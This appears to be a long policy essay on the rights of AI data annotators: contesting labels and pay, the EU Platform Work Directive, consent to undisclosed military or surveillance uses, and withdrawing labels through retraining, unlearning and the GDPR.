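Suppose Ruth's team also judged answers in which the chatbot used a slur that the user had not typed, and almost everyone called these harmful. The released chatbot still uses slurs that users haven't typed. Ruth can see this happen but can't tell why. The requester might have discarded the labels, the reward model might have learned something else from them, or a later stage of training might have undone their effect. Only the requester can retrain the reward model with and without the team's labels, which would help distinguish these explanations.

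A clear gap between what Ruth's team said and what the chatbot does is reason enough for the requester to investigate, even if she hasn't proved the cause. But her claim to a better chatbot is no stronger than that of any user who encounters the slur. She has a particular grievance if the company tells the public that human reviewers approved of such answers. The company then owes her a correction, even if it doesn't change the chatbot. This complaint most needs an outside judge, because the company's own staff will be reluctant to rule that it misled the public.

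Annotators who object to a product have had to go public. In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's search results and its chatbot Bard for the vendor Appen, wrote to the senators leading a hearing on AI. He warned that raters often had too little time to check longer answers, and that exploiting raters could make the product more dangerous. About two weeks later, Appen fired Stackhouse and five others who had been pressing for better pay and conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union filed charges with the US labour board, naming Google and Appen as joint employers. The raters then regained their jobs and received back pay, according to *Organizing Update*, a bulletin from the Communications Workers of America.

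The raters won, but the remedy settled only whether they could keep their jobs. It did not include a ruling on whether Bard was giving dangerous answers or on how long a rater needs to check an answer.

### Disputes about pay and accounts

Most existing channels likewise deal with whether the annotator gets paid and keeps her account. These questions are urgent for her, but resolving them doesn't change the model.

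On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject an annotator's work and refuse to pay for it. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who commission data work on such platforms. These requesters often used improvised entry tests and automatic checks to decide whose work to accept, and tended to mention workers only when blaming them for bad results. The paper also describes mass rejections, in which a requester rejects a large amount of legitimate work to get extra labour without paying, and reports that Amazon was slow to respond.

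Ruth would find it hard even to raise a problem with such a requester. Rothschild and colleagues point out that annotators have to do so online, often through the platform, with someone who has far more power than they do. If the requester already considers dissenting labels bad data, Ruth's appeal over her pay will go to someone inclined to see her disagreement as the mistake.

Public reporting standards have the same gap. The nonprofit Partnership on AI drafted a *Transparency Template* of questions that companies should answer about their data workers. The questions cover how workers can raise questions and contest rejected work, whether a platform worker facing suspension can appeal, and whether the company tracks how quickly it answers workers' queries. A company could answer all of them well and still give Ruth no way to challenge a consensus meeting, a majority vote or the behaviour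 of the finished chatbot.

The two kinds of dispute overlap. If the vendor docks Ruth's pay because she disagreed with the majority about slurs, whoever hears her appeal has to consider whether "harmful" was a reasonable answer. She might win back the money, but the label in the dataset would still be "acceptable".

### What European law now gives annotators

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives the most detailed legal right to contest decisions about platform work. Its preamble mentions crowdwork platforms that split small online jobs among many people, and gives "tagging", which is annotation, as an example, though most of the public discussion has been about couriers and taxi drivers.

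Whether the directive applies depends on where the annotator works. It covers someone in Milan who labels data for an American platform, but not someone in Nairobi who labels data for a European one. It doesn't cover Ruth if she lives in the United States, like most of Google's raters at GlobalLogic. Its rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees, and workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those the platform hires directly. The directive doesn't cover platforms that organise volunteers. It may also exclude an office where a manager hands out the work in person, because its definition of a platform requires automated systems that monitor workers or help to make decisions about them.

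Suppose Ruth did work in Milan, and the platform's software refused to pay for a batch because too many of her labels disagreed with the majority. She would have the right to:

- know in advance the main factors that the software considers and how much each one counts
- get written reasons for the refusal, no later than the day it takes effect
- discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to do the job
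- ask for a review and get a proper written reply within two weeks.

If the refusal infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or compensate her, and change the software if necessary. Only a human could decide to close her account. In court, a judge could order the platform to hand over confidential evidence, possibly including the guideline it had graded her against.

The right to a review has an exception for "business users", but that exception probably doesn't cover freelance annotators. EU law defines business users as people who sell to consumers, and annotators sell their work to companies.

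All these rights concern decisions that significantly affect the worker, such as those about her pay, her access to tasks or her account. At the deadline, the European Commission also referred to contesting decisions that affect working conditions, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A chatbot that repeats slurs to strangers doesn't affect Ruth's working conditions. She could use the directive to challenge the agreement score that cost her money, and so force the platform to explain how it treats dissent, but not to get her label counted, the guideline changed or the chatbot retrained. Data protection law may help her with some of the records, but it raises separate problems.

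Most annotators in Europe still have little means of enforcing even these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until they do. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). They appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in a Hungarian report on the same count, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

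### Would hearing objections cost too much and take too long?

A rough calculation suggests that a process like this would not ruin a requester like Ruth's, even at the scale of modern annotation. Anthropic's contractors produced about 133 million exchanges in a year. If one in a thousand led to an objection, and each objection took ten minutes to settle, the reviews would take about 22,000 hours, or a year's work for 12 full-time staff. Many objections would take far longer than ten minutes, especially those about guidelines. But one ruling on a guideline can settle thousands of labels at once, and software could resolve many disputes about the record.

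Reviews may also find enough mistakes to be worth doing. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. These decisions concerned accounts rather than labels, and the workers were reporting their own cases, but a system that wrongly cuts people off that often would benefit from an appeals process.

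Delay is a more serious problem, since a typical contract for preference data lasts only six weeks. If every objection stopped the work for two weeks, a few determined people could hold up a release. The requester can avoid this by continuing the work while it considers an objection. It could leave a disputed label out of the next training run, or keep both versions of the label and retrain the reward model later if the ruling matters. But a clearly dangerous guideline would add more bad labels with every new batch, so the requester should have somebody who can suspend it within a day.

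### Could persistent objectors take over?

People who frequently object aren't necessarily right or typical. The consensus meetings at GlobalLogic favoured the more domineering rater, and an appeals process could favour whoever has the most time and stamina. The hotel chain that bribes annotators could also pay them to file complaints. If the requester gave in to avoid trouble, a small group would set the policy for everyone else.

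Counting objectors instead of complaints helps, as does having disputed cases heard by a randomly chosen panel of annotators instead of volunteers. Suppose a tenth of the annotators belong to an organised group. If the requester picks five annotators at random, the group has less than a 1% chance of holding a majority. If the requester asks for volunteers, all five might be members. The panel should see the arguments without knowing who made them or how often that person has complained before.

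It is better to limit repeat appeals on the same point than to cap the number of complaints. A cap would be simpler, but it would stop an annotator who keeps finding real errors from reporting them. A panel of annotators should only decide whether the requester applied its own rules properly. Even if its members are chosen at random, the panel represents only annotators, so it has no better claim than Ruth to decide what everybody's chatbot may say.

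### Would annotators dare to object?

The Google raters' case shows why many annotators wouldn't complain openly. Munir and colleagues describe annotators who already hide their own views to protect their pay, and such annotators are unlikely to speak up. If a complaints office receives no complaints, the reason may only be that people are afraid of it.

Workers at GlobalLogic have made similar allegations. They say the company responded to a union drive by banning the use of internal social channels, which remote staff had relied on to talk to each other (HR Grapevine, 2025). Ricardo Levario, a teacher who had become a senior rater, kept using them and lost his job. American law offers limited protection, because the labour board can order a company to reinstate workers with back pay but can't impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable (Fortune, 2025). The risk of such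 an order may not deter a company that wants to silence critics.

The European directive is stricter. It forbids platforms from punishing people for complaining under its rules. If a worker presents facts that suggest she lost her account for complaining, the platform has to prove it had a different reason. But this only protects complaints about the rights in the directive, such as the right to a review of unpaid work. It probably wouldn't protect Ruth if she complained only that the chatbot repeats slurs.

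A vendor could better protect an annotator who objects by keeping her name from the people who assign her work and those who decide her case. Someone would still need to know her name to check the log and send her the reply, and that person should work for neither her manager nor the policy team. In a group of 40, colleagues may recognise her arguments anyway, so the vendor should also have to explain any cut in her work in the following months.

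None of this helps if the work disappears. After the six raters returned to Appen, its contract with Google ended. Contracts end for many reasons, and a rule against dismissing individual critics doesn't oblige a requester to keep buying from their employer. Toni Allen, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, said the episode showed what happens in AI when the people doing the work have "no say in the process".

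## Can annotators consent to uses nobody can yet name?

The six raters Appen fired at least knew that they were rating Google's products. Many annotators can't object to a product because they don't know what it is. A requester might reply that the annotators agreed to this when they took the job, but that holds only if clicking "accept" amounted to valid consent.

### What an ordinary contract leaves out

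Ethicists generally set four conditions for valid consent. The person must have the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily, and the other party must do only what she agreed to. For example, a patient who consents to an operation on her left knee has not consented to one on her right.

Suppose Ruth's contract allows the vendor and its clients to use her labels "for any lawful purpose". It covers pay, deadlines and confidentiality, but doesn't describe the client or the product. She may not understand even those terms. When Treiman and colleagues offered players an explanation of how their data would train an AI, most didn't read it. Most of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English. Whether Ruth agreed voluntarily depends on how else she could earn a living.

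The contract seems to do best on scope, because most things a client might do with labels are lawful. But the phrase meets the condition on scope only by being so broad that Ruth can't tell what she is accepting, so the contract fails the condition on information.

People can still consent to uses they can't foresee. Someone who gives tissue to a biobank doesn't know which diseases researchers will study with it, but she knows they will use it for medical research, and usually that an ethics committee will review new studies. She has agreed to a kind of use and to a way of deciding about new ones, while Ruth's contract includes neither.

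### How labels outgrow the job

Any limit on how labels are used is hard to keep, because a company can copy them and reuse them for years. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI used annotators' labels to build a system that detects hateful, sexual and violent text. Other developers can also use the system, and the paper presents it as a way to moderate, evaluate and guide language models. One annotator's label on a threatening message could therefore help filter a customer's website, test a new model and shape how that model behaves.

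General-purpose models widen the range of possible uses further. If Ruth's labels made a chatbot more helpful to students, they may still affect its answers after the developer sells it to an army. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists deals that brought the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA, first built for civilian uses, into defence work. The Intercept (2026) describes a Pentagon contract related to OpenAI's deployment on a classified network. Annotators who worked on early versions of these models weren't on a military project, and the people who hired them may not have expected military use either.

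Knowing the vendor's name wouldn't have helped them to guess. Scale AI's clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, according to AFP.

### Annotators who did not know

Project Maven, by contrast, had a military purpose from the start. The Pentagon hired Google to develop AI that would help analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork platform that later became Figure Eight. The platform's workers labeled objects in the images so that the software could learn to tell buildings from trees. Officials hoped eventually to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

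Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could reveal their names, but "Most of the time, it's kept anonymous." A former worker said people usually got a reason for the task, such as drawing boxes around a product to help machines recognise it. Such a description can be true and still omit the fact that would make someone refuse.

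Google's own employees protested against the project, several resigned, and the company said it would not renew the contract. Pleskow knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. They may not have objected, but they were scattered across countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and many may never have known they took part.

Two accounts from February 2026 describe similar secrecy. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that US military agencies had awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, two of which mention the Somali language. Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen between 2015 and 2018, while US forces were fighting in Somalia. He was living in a refugee camp in Kenya, and he and his friends used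 to ask one another what the recordings were for.

Despite the headline, the reporters could not establish that Ismail's transcripts reached the military. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets to sell, so one dataset could have had several buyers. A manager of its Somali teams remembered a project that made him feel "part of a war somewhere", and said he couldn't get further answers. Managers who didn't know how the data would be used couldn't have told the annotators.

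In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls labeling satellite and aerial photographs on Mechanical Turk for a requester called GeoHIVE. A geologist by training, she enjoyed marking tortoises in the Galápagos and looking for whales and nesting cranes. Several years later, the instructions changed and she had to mark border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. She did a few sets, at 25 to 65 cents each, and then stopped. She later learned that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

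Kauffman doesn't know what the border images were for and accepts that they may have served a good project. Her case shows that an annotator can consent to a requester's early tasks and reasonably refuse its later ones. She also had to infer a lot from the pictures. Both accounts from 2026 describe work people had done years earlier, when knowing its purpose could still have changed their decision.

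### Two consent forms

Academic projects can be more open, and two have published details of what their annotators agreed to. *LOKI* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI models can recognise AI-generated video, images, audio, text and 3D objects. Its annotators agreed that their labels could be used in research papers, conference presentations and "other related scholarly activities". They could leave at any time without penalty.

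The annotators also acknowledged that some of the material might be AI-generated and that knowing this might influence their judgment, and they agreed to try to stay objective. A requester who worries that a task's purpose will sway annotators could likewise disclose it and ask them to guard against bias, instead of hiding it.

Another, less useful clause in the form has annotators declare that they are "aware of the broader implications" of their work, such as bias, fairness and the effects of AI on society. Signing it doesn't teach them what those implications are. The form gives no example as specific as the risk that someone could use the annotators' notes on what gave a fake video away to make a more convincing fake.

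For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) hired 20 student assistants at the University of Kassel to identify animals that look alike, such as jaguars and leopards. Each student received a document explaining the project's purpose and their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and agreed to scientific use of the labels. The researchers then released the labels under a licence that forbids anyone who downloads them from using them commercially.

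Anyone can download the Kassel labels, and the researchers accept no responsibility for users who break the limits on their use. Ye and colleagues instead make people request access, which gives the researchers a chance to ask what the data are for. Neither team's limits would necessarily satisfy someone like Kauffman, because a government laboratory could do scholarly, non-commercial research on surveillance. Herde and colleagues say that annotators can revoke their consent, but the team deleted the records linking names to labels before publication, which makes revoking it harder.

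### Are annotators research subjects?

Universities often have an ethics board that checks consent. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule require an institutional review board to approve most research on human subjects, or to confirm that it is exempt. The regulations were based on the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three principles: respect for persons, benefits that outweigh the risks, and a fair distribution of both.

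Under the rule, a human subject is a living person *about* whom a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that most labels are information *from* a worker about something else. A worker who marks the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence. Researchers often do this labeling themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own experiments, so a crowdworker doing the same job is an extra member of the team. If everyone who supplied information to a study were a subject, the researchers' colleagues would be subjects too.

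But Kaushik and colleagues think workers clearly are subjects when researchers randomly assign them to different conditions to learn which produces better data. Review boards may still exempt such studies if the risks are low. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board considered building language datasets with crowdworkers exempt from its oversight, including experiments on how to collect the data.

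Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, consider the boundary less clear. A person's labels on hate speech can reveal their politics, and Mechanical Turk automatically reports how long each task took. The researchers found 703 papers at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers, and only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption. They point out that paying people doesn't remove the need for review and researchers can't exempt themselves.

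Ruth's status would probably depend on which of Coyne's roles she has. She resembles research staff if she applies the company's policy, and a research subject if she reports whether she finds a reply offensive.

Researchers can also avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects labels and releases them with anonymous worker numbers, without studying the workers. Another team studies the workers through the released data, without contacting them. A single team that did both would need approval, but two separate teams may not. Kaushik and colleagues cite researchers who used public datasets to train models that predict which worker wrote a text. To close this loophole, they propose requiring review whenever researchers collect data from people and release data that others could use to study them.

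Even then, review boards would miss most of the uses that trouble annotators. The rule generally doesn't cover research inside companies, as Shmueli and colleagues note. It also instructs boards not to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board could check that a satellite-image project paid fairly and protected workers' names without asking whether the labels might later guide drones.

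Kaushik and colleagues conclude that employment law should protect annotators who aren't research subjects, but it gives crowdworkers little protection. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, contrasts them with typical workers in many developed countries, who can sue a bad employer or complain to a government agency.

### Four ways to ask

Whatever the law requires, a requester that wants valid consent has to choose how often to ask for it and how specific to be.

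| Model | What Ruth accepts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent, once | Anything the contract allows | Cheap and simple | She can't tell what she is accepting |
| Consent by category | Some kinds of use, such as consumer products but not weapons | The client can stay anonymous | Someone has to classify every use honestly |
| Renewed consent | Each new use when it arises | She knows what the use is | The requester has to find her and get an answer |
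| Licence with payment | Listed uses, with a fee for each reuse | She shares in the later income | The fee may be tiny, and paying her is not the same as asking her |

Kauffman proposes a simple version of consent by category, in which annotators could opt out of projects to build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask applicants about the music they like and the devices they own, and use the answers to decide who sees which tasks. She asks why she can't exclude herself from work she objects to if a platform can exclude her because she doesn't own an iPhone. Her proposal would also work for classified projects, because annotators could avoid them without learning who the client was.

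However, clients would have to tell the vendor accurately what the labels were for when they ordered them, and anyone who bought a finished dataset would have to accept the same restrictions. General-purpose models fit these categories badly. A developer that sells its chatbot to armed forces can't honestly describe work on it as purely civilian, so annotators who refuse all military uses might have to give up some of the best-paid jobs, though they would at least be making that choice themselves.

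Renewed consent gives annotators the best information, but it becomes unworkable if requesters have to ask too often. Suppose a requester writes to 50,000 former annotators about a new use, 60% reply, and 90% of those agree. If silence counts as refusal, the requester can use the labels of only 54% of the annotators. If silence counts as agreement, it can use the labels of 94%, but many of them will never have seen the question. The requester also has to keep everyone's contact details for years, which is a privacy risk.

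Combining the two models would avoid much of this trouble. Annotators could choose categories of use when they join, and the requester would write to them again only about a use outside them. The requester would then need to write about a change from marking tortoises to marking border crossings, but not about a new version of the same chatbot.

### What Karya has paid

Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to produce data in Indian languages with few datasets, is an example of the fourth model. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes the problem that royalties are meant to solve: someone may earn an extra ₹10,000 a month making recordings that a company keeps using long after the wages stop. Karya pays more than the usual rate and promises to pay workers again whenever it resells a dataset they helped make.

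Karya reports that it had paid workers $4.42 million by July 2026 and had signed up more than 200,000 people, an average of about $22 each, though some may have done little or no work. It also says that 81% of its income from data contracts went directly to workers in one recent financial year. The work is meant to supplement workers' income temporarily, and TIME reports that nobody can earn more than about $1,500 through the app.

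But these figures are for wages and don't show what anyone has earned from reuse. Policy Circle describes the royalty payments as "thin" and the model as small. So Karya has shown that a data company can pass most of its income to workers, but not that royalties add much to what they earn.

Royalties would probably bring even less to people who compare chatbot answers. Speech recordings in a rarely recorded language can stay useful for years, but Lambert notes that comparisons work best with the family of models that produced the answers. Ruth would also earn no resale royalty if a requester reused her labels in its own next model, so her licence would have to set a fee for each new model. If 1,000 annotators had earned $1 million for a batch of labels and the fee were 5% of that, each would receive an average of $50 per model.

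A fee like that could make reuse fairer, but it can't replace consent. Kauffman feared that her labels had helped catch people trying to cross a border, and a royalty would hardly have eased her regret.

### Refusing when you need the money

All four models assume that annotators can say no. Kauffman joined Mechanical Turk while recovering from health problems and calls it her only option, and Ismail was living in a refugee camp. Under the Common Rule, boards must require extra safeguards for vulnerable groups, including economically disadvantaged people. An annotator who can't afford to turn down work may sign a consent form only because she needs the money.

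Needing money doesn't make consent worthless. If it did, poor people could never validly accept a job. But need does make refusing expensive, and a vendor can change how expensive it is. Suppose Ruth earns $1,000 a month from five equal projects. If the vendor closes the accounts of people who turn work down, refusing one project costs her $1,000 a month. If she can decline it without penalty, refusing costs her $200, or less if the vendor offers her something else. Refusing still costs her money, but many more people could afford to lose $200 than $1,000.

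Kauffman's decision supports this. She needed the income, but she could stop doing GeoHIVE's tasks and look for others on the same platform. That freedom was useful only because the examples revealed the tasks' purpose. Ismail heard disconnected clips of people talking in markets and at meetings, and couldn't work out what they were for.

Annotators therefore need an explanation of the work before they can exercise a right to decline it. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, wants companies to disclose the client and the purpose, because people blame themselves when they find out later that their work put others in danger. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers "absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on", especially when it is morally or politically controversial. If the client's name has to stay secret, the vendor could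 still disclose the purpose.

A vendor could easily evade Munir and colleagues' condition that refusing shouldn't hurt an annotator's ratings or future work by offering her fewer tasks. As with complaints, the vendor could hide refusals from the staff who assign work, and an outside auditor could check whether annotators who refused got less work afterwards. A small vendor with only one project would have no other work to offer, so an annotator who refused would lose income even if her record was protected.

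Requesters might worry that if everyone uneasy about surveillance declines to label images of suspicious behaviour, the software will learn what looks suspicious from people who are comfortable with surveillance. That would be a real loss, and the requester should report it along with the dataset, but it can't justify tricking people who would decline into taking part. On Kutz's account of complicity, it also doesn't matter much that the vendor can usually replace an annotator who declines.

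The right to decline also has to come early enough. By the time Kauffman stopped, she had already submitted several sets of border crossings.

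## Can a label be withdrawn after a model has been trained on it?

Suppose Ruth, like Kauffman, has second thoughts about work she has already handed in. She labels chatbot answers in January, and the requester trains a reward model on her labels in March and releases a chatbot in June. In October she reads that an army has started using the chatbot, and she asks for her labels back.

### Four depths of withdrawal

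The requester could respond in any of four ways, each going further than the one before.

| What the requester does | What survives |
|---|---|
| Stops collecting labels from Ruth | All her existing labels, and every model that learned from them |
| Deletes her labels from its dataset | Those models, and any copies of the dataset that other organisations hold |
| Trains a new model without her labels | Old versions still in use, and anything the old models produced |
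| Adjusts the released model to remove her labels' effect | Downloaded copies of the model, anything it produced, and perhaps some of the effect itself |

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without retraining it from scratch.

No kind of withdrawal can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' speech recordings, comes out in successive releases that people can download. If a volunteer deletes her recordings, Mozilla can leave them out of the next release, but it can't retrieve the last one from everyone who has it. Likewise, a developer that lets people download its chatbot can't retrieve the copies they already have.

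A label can also affect later models. Suppose the June chatbot writes a million practice answers in September to help train its successor. The successor then learns indirectly from Ruth's labels, although none of those answers has her name or number attached. If the requester also used her labels to calibrate an AI judge, they may have influenced every grade the judge has given since then. Nobody could find and remove all of these effects, and the effects of one person's work are probably tiny.

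Ruth may not need the released model to be changed. If she wants no further part in military work, it is enough for the requester to delete her labels and keep them out of new models. She has a better case for changing the released model if the requester lied to her about its purpose, because she would not have supplied the labels had she known the truth.

Annotators also have a strong claim to withdraw labels that nobody paid for, because a requester that refused to pay for a label on the grounds that it was worthless has little reason to object to deleting it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that some platforms give requesters full rights over all the work they receive, including work they reject. It cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid.

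### Retraining one shard at a time

In 2019, a group led from the University of Toronto proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. To apply it to a reward model, the requester would divide the labels into equal groups, train a separate reward model on each group, and average the models' scores for each answer. Each label affects only one of these models, so removing it means retraining only that one. With 20 groups, this takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain them all. The requester can reduce this further by saving copies of each model during training, then restarting from the last copy made before the label was used.

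The savings shrink as requests accumulate. A request for one label, placed at random, misses any given shard with a probability of 0.95. Ten requests all miss it with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The average number of shards that ten requests touch is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8.

A hundred requests would touch nearly all 20.

Ruth has several hundred labels, so if the requester scattered them at random, her withdrawal alone would require retraining every shard. The requester should instead put each person's labels in a single shard. Even then, a large project would gain little from sharding. If 1% of 50,000 annotators withdrew over a year, about 42 would do so each month, and on average their labels would be in 17 or 18 of the 20 shards. The requester might as well retrain the whole reward model once a month, which is affordable if one graphics processor is enough, as it was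 for Min and colleagues.

Sharding can also make the reward model worse. If Min and colleagues had split their 15,000 comparisons into 20 shards, each model would have learned from only 750. The loss would be greatest for rare subjects. If 40 people labeled slurs, each shard would include two of them on average, and a model might learn very little about slurs from two people.

More importantly, none of this changes the chatbot. It learned from the old reward model's scores, so the requester would have to repeat the reinforcement learning with new scores. Sharding the chatbot as well would mean running 20 chatbots to produce each reply.

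### What unlearning can establish

Unlearning works well in simple cases. Take the earlier example, in which removing Ruth's ten votes from 100 comparisons lowers answer A's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.556. Before the removal, A's score leads by 0.405. Instead of retraining, the requester can start from the existing model and take one step towards the best fit for the other 90 comparisons. It divides the error in the current prediction by the curvature of the loss:

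change in A's lead = −(0.600 − 0.556) / 0.24 ≈ −0.185.

The lead falls to 0.220, which gives A a 0.555 chance of winning. After a second step, the result matches full retraining to four decimal places.

Nobody can calculate this step exactly for a chatbot, which has billions of parameters. Engineers use approximations, and they have no single right answer to check them against, because retraining twice without Ruth's labels would produce two different chatbots. At best, they can show that the adjusted model behaves like a typical retrained one on the tests they have chosen.

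Most research on unlearning in language models aims instead to remove harmful or unwanted content, such as instructions for making weapons, copyrighted text or private facts. One popular approach, borrowed from preference training, pushes the model away from the unwanted text by treating it as a rejected answer. Engineers can then check whether the model still produces the text. This suits a developer who wants a chatbot to stop explaining how to make a nerve agent, but it would be the wrong way to honour Ruth's request, because it could reverse her votes when she only wants them removed. Removing her ten votes for A leaves it with a 0.556 chance of winning. Pushing the model until it behaves as if she had voted for B ten times would leave A with 50 votes out of 100. If she had voted against slurs, this method could teach the chatbot to use more slurs.

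An auditor also cannot confirm a withdrawal by examining the model. Suppose Ruth, like every other annotator, had chosen A in six of her ten comparisons. A would have 60 of 100 votes with her labels and 54 of 90 without them, which is 0.60 in both cases. The reward model would be identical whether or not the requester had removed her labels. Because different sets of data can produce the same model, the proof has to come from the requester's records. An auditor would need a list of the labels used in each training run, and ideally the ability to repeat the run.

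This also means that Ruth may notice no change in the model even if the withdrawal is carried out honestly. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 preference pairs from OLMo 3's training data, and this had only a weak effect on its sycophancy. Ruth supplied only a few hundred labels. If the requester had trained the model with a strong privacy guarantee covering all her labels, it would already be close to what it would have been without them, so there would be little to unlearn.

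### Anonymity against withdrawal

To delete Ruth's labels, the requester has to know which ones are hers. Some researchers deliberately make this impossible. Díaz and colleagues propose a list of questions that developers should answer about their datasets, including whether annotators can withdraw their data later. They illustrate it with an imaginary project in which people who have experienced online harassment rate the toxicity of 20,000 tweets. These annotators can't withdraw their data later, because the team designed the project so that it can't link responses to individuals. The team tells annotators this, lets them stop at any time, and offers them a mailing list for news about the data's release.

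Anonymity makes sense here because a leak could expose people who have already been harassed. But the team also publishes each response with some details of the person who gave it, such as a broad age group. It groups these details so that nobody is uniquely identifiable. If somebody later managed to identify people anyway, the annotators could not get their responses removed.

In *A View From Somewhere*, Sony AI researchers Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers sets of three faces and asked which looked least like the other two. The dataset contains 638,180 judgments, an average of 388 per person, each stored with an identifier for the annotator and that person's age, nationality, ancestry and gender. If an annotator wanted to withdraw, the researchers could delete all her judgments, provided they could still tell which identifier was hers.

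Deleting her from the models would be harder. In one version, all annotators share a network that describes faces, and each has a separate set of weights recording how much they rely on features such as hair or face shape. The two parts are trained together. The researchers could delete her weights without changing anyone else's, but the shared network also learned from her judgments.

The researchers would lose very little if one annotator withdrew her judgments. Hers would be about 0.06% of the data, and a model trained on only an eighth of the judgments still predicted people's choices better than the existing face-recognition models did. However, the identifiers that make withdrawal possible also let strangers study her. From a few hundred judgments and her personal details, they could work out a good deal about how she sees other people's age and race.

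A requester could avoid much of this conflict by using random codes instead of names to identify labels. When Ruth finishes a batch, the software gives her a code and stores it with her labels, but keeps no record of her name. If she wants to withdraw the labels, she sends in the code. A new code for each batch would stop outsiders from connecting all her work. She would have to keep the codes safe, because nobody could replace a lost one. The requester could no longer check her consistency over time, and would need a separate record without the codes to pay her. A code could also help her prove to a vote buyer how she had labeled an answer, so the software should accept codes only for deleting labels, never for displaying them.

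### Is a label personal data?

Suppose again that Ruth works in Milan. Her right under the EU's GDPR to have her labels deleted depends first on whether they are her personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person.

The closest case, *Nowak*, concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It added that the comments were also information about the examiner. An annotator who grades a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the examiner.

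The court went further in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. Shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent comments to an EU agency, which replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court said that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. Ruth's view that an answer is harmful is therefore very likely to be her personal data, at least while somebody can link it to her. It is less clear that the outline of a scratch on a car reveals much about the annotator who drew it, but the vendor's record of who drew it and how long it took certainly does.

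However, the court also held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the names but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. This could badly weaken Ruth's rights. The vendor knows who she is and has duties towards her, but the AI company that trained the model may receive only numbered labels and so might have no duties towards her. The vendor would still have to tell her at the start who will get her labels, or at least what kind of company, because the court judged the duty to disclose recipients from the sender's point of view.

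### Access, objection and erasure

If the labels are her personal data, Ruth has the right to ask the company for a copy of them and to ask what it uses them for. The company normally has a month to reply. It can withhold material that would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and this right doesn't clearly require it to work out how her labels affected a model.

Ruth can also have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak*, the court explained that a candidate can't use this right to improve his wrong answers, since they accurately show what he knew at the time. But if somebody had mixed up two candidates' scripts, the record would be inaccurate. By the same reasoning, Ruth could insist on a correction if she pressed "harmful" and the file says "acceptable", but not to replace a judgment she has come to regret.

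Her power to stop the company from using the labels depends on its legal justification for having them.

| Justification | What Ruth can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Her consent | Withdraw it at any time | Training that took place before she withdrew stays lawful |
| Her contract | Ask for erasure once the company no longer needs the labels for the contract | She has no general right to object before then |
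| The company's legitimate interest | Object because of her particular situation | The company can continue if it proves compelling reasons that outweigh hers |

Companies can also refuse to erase data they need for a legal claim, or when erasure would seriously damage scientific research. If a company can't tell which labels are Ruth's, it doesn't have to collect more information about her to find out. But the law lets her supply extra information that identifies them, such as a cloakroom code.

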